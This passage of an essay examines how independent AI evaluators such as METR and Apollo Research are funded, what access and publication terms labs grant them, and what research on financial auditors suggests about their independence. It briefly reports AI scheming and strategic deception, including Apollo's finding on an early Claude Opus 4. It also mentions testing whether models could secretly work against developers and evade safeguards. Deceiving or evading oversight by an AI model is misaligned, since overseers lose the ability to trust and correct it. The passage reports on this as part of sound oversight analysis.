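METR accepts free use of the labs' models, which it describes as significant. If a lab stopped providing this, METR could buy some of it. But no donor can supply an unreleased model or a lab's incident records, so METR now depends on the labs mostly for this access.

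Apollo Research has taken a more commercial route. It tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It started with a grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and was still looking for funding when it published its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, citing growing market demand for its research and evaluations. It set up a separate team to build products for monitoring AI agents and added governance rules to protect its mission.

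*The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post published alongside the announcement, argues that some tools can make advanced AI safer and also earn a profit. Dario Amodei makes much the same argument about controllable models. The argument is convincing for monitoring software, since customers presumably want it to work. It is less convincing for published evaluations, because a lab may value the test but dislike the publicity. Apollo could also end up evaluating a company that buys its products.

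Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists 16 evaluations of new models or pairs of models since August 2024, 12 of them for OpenAI. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn about assessors that become dependent on regular contracts from one company. Apollo's list doesn't show who paid for each evaluation, and it includes findings unfavorable to the labs. Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, without stating a reason on that page. An evaluator can therefore publicly withhold its verdict, which is a modest form of refusal.

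### When a government changes the task

Public money makes an evaluator less dependent on labs, but officials can then redefine its work. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was set up under President Biden to test advanced models. In 2025, the government changed the definition of the institute's work without setting a target for it. Wired reported that March that a new agreement for the institute's research partners no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the desired skills, and called for them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

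Several partners kept working with the institute after its name changed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published three months later, describes an expanded partnership. CAISI's staff had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and built an attack that worked about half the time. Anthropic lists CAISI among its outside evaluators, and METR still lists its membership of the institute's research consortium under the old name.

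Staying with CAISI was easy to defend because it still tested models for dangers in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, as safety researchers had always wanted. The new instructions threatened fairness work more, because a partner that wanted to continue it could no longer cite a government request. METR's British and European funders could also change their priorities, though METR has enough other donors to survive losing one of them.

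### What labs asked for in return for access

In the early projects, labs controlled everything an evaluator could publish. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that people should not think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In a January 2026 review of the field, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that evaluators often still had limited access, information and time.

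Terms have since improved, but unevenly. None of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had the right to approve it. But when METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR published both the original and updated versions of its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing both versions takes little work and lets readers see how a review changed after the lab responded to it.

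The investigation of the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026 shows how much depends on the lab's cooperation. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, but also that they had worried about discouraging labs from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

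In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its talks, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The labs' concern was legitimate, because an evaluator could pass trade secrets to a rival. But details of how a lab trains a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

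### The terms of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says were fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was cut.

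Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and freedom. It plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. A lab has good reason to see how a new partner handles dangerous biological information first, but this arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by publishing the standard for moving up a tier.

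OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can talk to |
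| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second, broader project is not yet settled |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

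OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports and, under the terms it announced, request delays in publication. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions.

Each of these terms favours some findings over others.

| Term | What it rewards | What it could suppress |
|---|---|---|
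| The lab approves the report | Findings the lab can live with | Any conclusion |
| The lab redacts secrets | Conclusions that rest on shareable evidence | Proof that depends on details of training |
| The lab can ask for a delay | Patience and good relations | A warning that is only useful early |
| The lab approves which staff may talk | Official explanations | Doubts among staff whom nobody thought to list |
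| The lab and evaluator agree on a narrow task | Depth on one question | Problems outside it |

The rule on conversations with staff may matter most. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. The rule helps keep gossip out of Apollo's reports, but an employee who has noticed a problem may be the only person who knows where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

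These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes come largely from the assessors' own announcements.

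Apollo Research and METR both accepted less than they had asked for. On 29 September, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access", but seven weeks later it agreed to an approved list of staff. It called the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation and did not claim that OpenAI had met its standard. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the one METR had proposed. Both evaluators will probably learn more than they could from outside, and they can refuse a second round if the first goes badly.

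Mowshowitz noticed a larger gap in that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR can publish on Anthropic's practices but may not access customer data. The public therefore would not learn from either arrangement whether a client such as the Pentagon was respecting a lab's red lines.

### What research on auditors found

Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it audited the company's accounts. Koivula and Tlaie cite this case and summarise research on financial auditing as showing that such incentives bias findings towards what managers want. Credit ratings are a clear example. Standard & Poor's used to charge investors for its bond ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared its ratings with those of Moody's, which already charged issuers, and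 found that Standard & Poor's ratings rose after the switch.

The best experiment comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew their readings might be rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't prove that payment alone was responsible. METR's funding policy changes only who pays, and labs still choose their evaluators.

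Rotation seems to help too. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied Chinese audits in which the lead partner had to change after a fixed period. They found that auditors corrected company accounts more often in the outgoing partner's last year and the incoming partner's first. People are apparently more careful when a successor will soon see their work. The labs, however, have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also tie each evaluator more closely to one company.

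Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. Even examiners with legal powers can be too lenient. State and federal examiners take turns rating many American banks on the same scale, and Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. They attributed the gap partly to state examiners' concern for the local economy, and found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

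METR's staff have no such powers, and there are only six of them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that a team this small would spend most of its time keeping up with the paperwork, whereas large banks get teams of examiners and rotate them. A bank also cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic could bring its arrangement closer to the banking model by committing to host evaluators for several years and letting an outside body choose their replacements.
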